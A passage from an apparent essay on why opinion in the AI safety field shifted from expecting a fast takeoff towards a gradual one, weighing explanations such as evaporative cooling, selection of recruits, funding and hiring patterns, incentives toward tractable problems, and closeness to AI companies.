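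The theory has lost some of its support. Yudkowsky drew on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) concludes that after the flood failed to come, Martin recanted, her group broke up and its members stopped seeking converts, the opposite of what the book reported. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post about Kelly's article, also lists misconduct by the researchers, including fake psychic messages, and says the finding should affect how people regard Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky's other examples don't depend on the book, but they are anecdotes. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits Russell Hardin with proposing the same mechanism earlier, in a book on rational choice.

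MIRI in 2017 is the closest match to the usual version of evaporative cooling, in which doubters leave, since Taylor doubted the leaders' timelines and left. The exit claim about the whole field requires the reverse, with pessimists leaving out of despair. The libertarians on Yudkowsky's mailing list left because of insults rather than despair. If pessimists' departures had kept prompting more departures for years, we would expect hardly any pessimists to remain, but people with a p(doom) above 70% were still answering surveys in 2026.

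Hirschman's theory fits the direction of the exit claim better. But both theories describe what happens to a group when people leave, and AI safety was gaining members much faster than it was losing them.

### Who comes in

If newcomers did most to change the field's opinion, it matters how they came to join. *But have they engaged with the arguments?* quotes an argument by the economist Philip Trammell. In his account, people meet an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, and hear a first round of arguments for it. Those who aren't convinced lose interest, and the others go on to a second round. After several rounds, nearly everyone who knows the arguments well believes the claim, whether or not it is true.

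For example, suppose an argument has five steps and each person has an 80% chance of accepting each one. About a third of people will accept all five. They will notice that everyone else who got that far agrees with them, and that each sceptic stopped at a step that 80% of people find reasonable, so every sceptic will look slightly foolish to them.

Trammell's filter removes people who aren't worried enough, so it would have made the field more pessimistic. It was probably strongest around 2015, when there were few jobs and most people entered the field after reading long arguments, many of them Yudkowsky's. Once someone could join by answering an advertisement for a machine-learning engineer, they no longer had to accept every step of those arguments first. If so, later recruits were less likely to believe in fast takeoff because entry had become easier, even if the arguments were as persuasive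 as ever. This is a guess, because nobody recorded recruits' beliefs at the time, but it would explain the model's most important number without assuming that any believers gave up.

### Money and jobs

Funding and hiring are therefore the most obvious rival explanation. About 94% of the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list work for organisations that started in 2016 or later. The largest categories are language model safety, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside the models) and a broad group of other, mostly experimental research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta employ 90 of the people on the list, though some readers thought that figure was too low. The UK's AI Security Institute employs another 50. Byrnes, who expects the danger to come from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, is listed as a one-person organisation.

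These employers didn't have to reject people who expected a fast takeoff, because a job testing today's language models appeals most to someone who thinks those models have a lot in common with the dangerous systems to come. That view fits naturally with expecting gradual progress. There are exceptions, such as Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and thinks a hard takeoff is likely.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for its tenth cohort, in the summer of 2026, and about 120 received offers. On the experimental track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, machine-learning engineering 17.5% and mathematics 7%. Theorists could apply to a separate track, and a scoring rule from 2026 can't explain what happened before 2022. But a programme that chose people this way would favour experimental research even without asking applicants for their views on takeoff.

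Timing is a problem for this explanation. Most of the hiring came after 2020, but Clarke and colleagues had already found a decline in worry about sudden superintelligence in August 2020, among people who were already in the field. The field grew from an estimated 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2020. That is about 19% a year, the same rate as in the model, but only 20 more people. In a field that small, five or six departures or one persuasive essay could have mattered as much as hiring did.

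### Tractable problems and hard ones

In late 2024 Wentworth argued that the field rewards people for working on tractable problems, whether or not solving them would make powerful AI safe. Someone who spends two years on a hard problem may well have nothing to publish, while a colleague who chose an easier one has papers to show funders and employers. The first researcher runs out of money or switches to something easier, and over time the field fills up with people who work on easier problems.

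This selection effect doesn't depend on despair, but it could still have removed believers in fast takeoff at a higher rate, since people who expect only one chance have more reason to attempt the hardest problems before dangerous systems arrive. It also matches some of the evidence about individuals. Möhn had too few results to keep his funding, and MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations because they doubted it would produce enough in time.

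However, the decline of theoretical work has other possible causes. One theoretical researcher whom MIRI once funded agreed with much of Wentworth's diagnosis but partly blamed MIRI, which in this researcher's view was badly organised and ignored useful work in learning theory and control theory because it hadn't invented them. Causation could also run the other way. People who already expected a slow takeoff would sensibly choose to experiment on current systems, because they would expect those systems to resemble the dangerous ones.

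### Working with the companies

A 2026 essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, offers a third explanation, which combines persuasion with the attractions of working for AI companies. Its author joined OpenAI in 2021 and now regrets having been so deferential to the company. ("Pessimization" is the author's word for people achieving the opposite of what they say they want.)

In this account, the change began around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. Christiano supplied the main arguments. He made the case for slow takeoff in 2018, described more gradual kinds of catastrophe in 2019, and argued that developers might build AGI with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers could start work on alignment immediately, using the systems they had. Christiano was working at OpenAI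 when he published the 2018 and 2019 posts, and according to the essay, people took his good judgement as a reason to trust the company's strategy too.

After that, the author thinks, almost any project at an AI company could pass as safety work. One example is WebGPT, a system that browsed the internet for answers. Several safety-minded researchers worked on it, partly on the grounds that looking things up would make a model more honest. WebGPT was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, whose release drew billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano has defended his own contribution, a method of training models on human feedback, and argues that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT, but the author finds this unconvincing.

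Takeoff could be faster if there is an "overhang". If developers build a powerful system cheaply, they can quickly spend far more on it, and its abilities may jump. Some safety researchers concluded that it was better to use up the easy gains early, so that later progress would be slower. Christiano wrote that he would much rather the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion. The author objects that early progress usually helps people make more progress later. Safety researchers also found reasons to speed up one input after another, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back.

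The overhang argument would give people at AI companies a convenient reason to think their work could make takeoff smoother. But the argument is about avoiding a sudden takeoff, so anyone who uses it must take that possibility seriously. It therefore better explains why researchers were willing to work for these companies than why they stopped expecting a fast takeoff.

The essay is more useful as evidence that people kept quiet. It describes a strong fear of publicly criticising powerful people, and a wish to stay within networks of money and influence that made it hard to consider alternatives. The author had strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI, and was horrified to rediscover this years later. One person's memory can't establish how common such behaviour was, but it shows how a critical view could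 become less prominent on the forum while its supporters and the people who voted it down all stayed in the field.

The essay criticizes Christiano but says he was right that takeoff would be much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Researchers who watched language models improve gradually from 2018 onwards had a reason to move towards Christiano's view regardless of who paid them.
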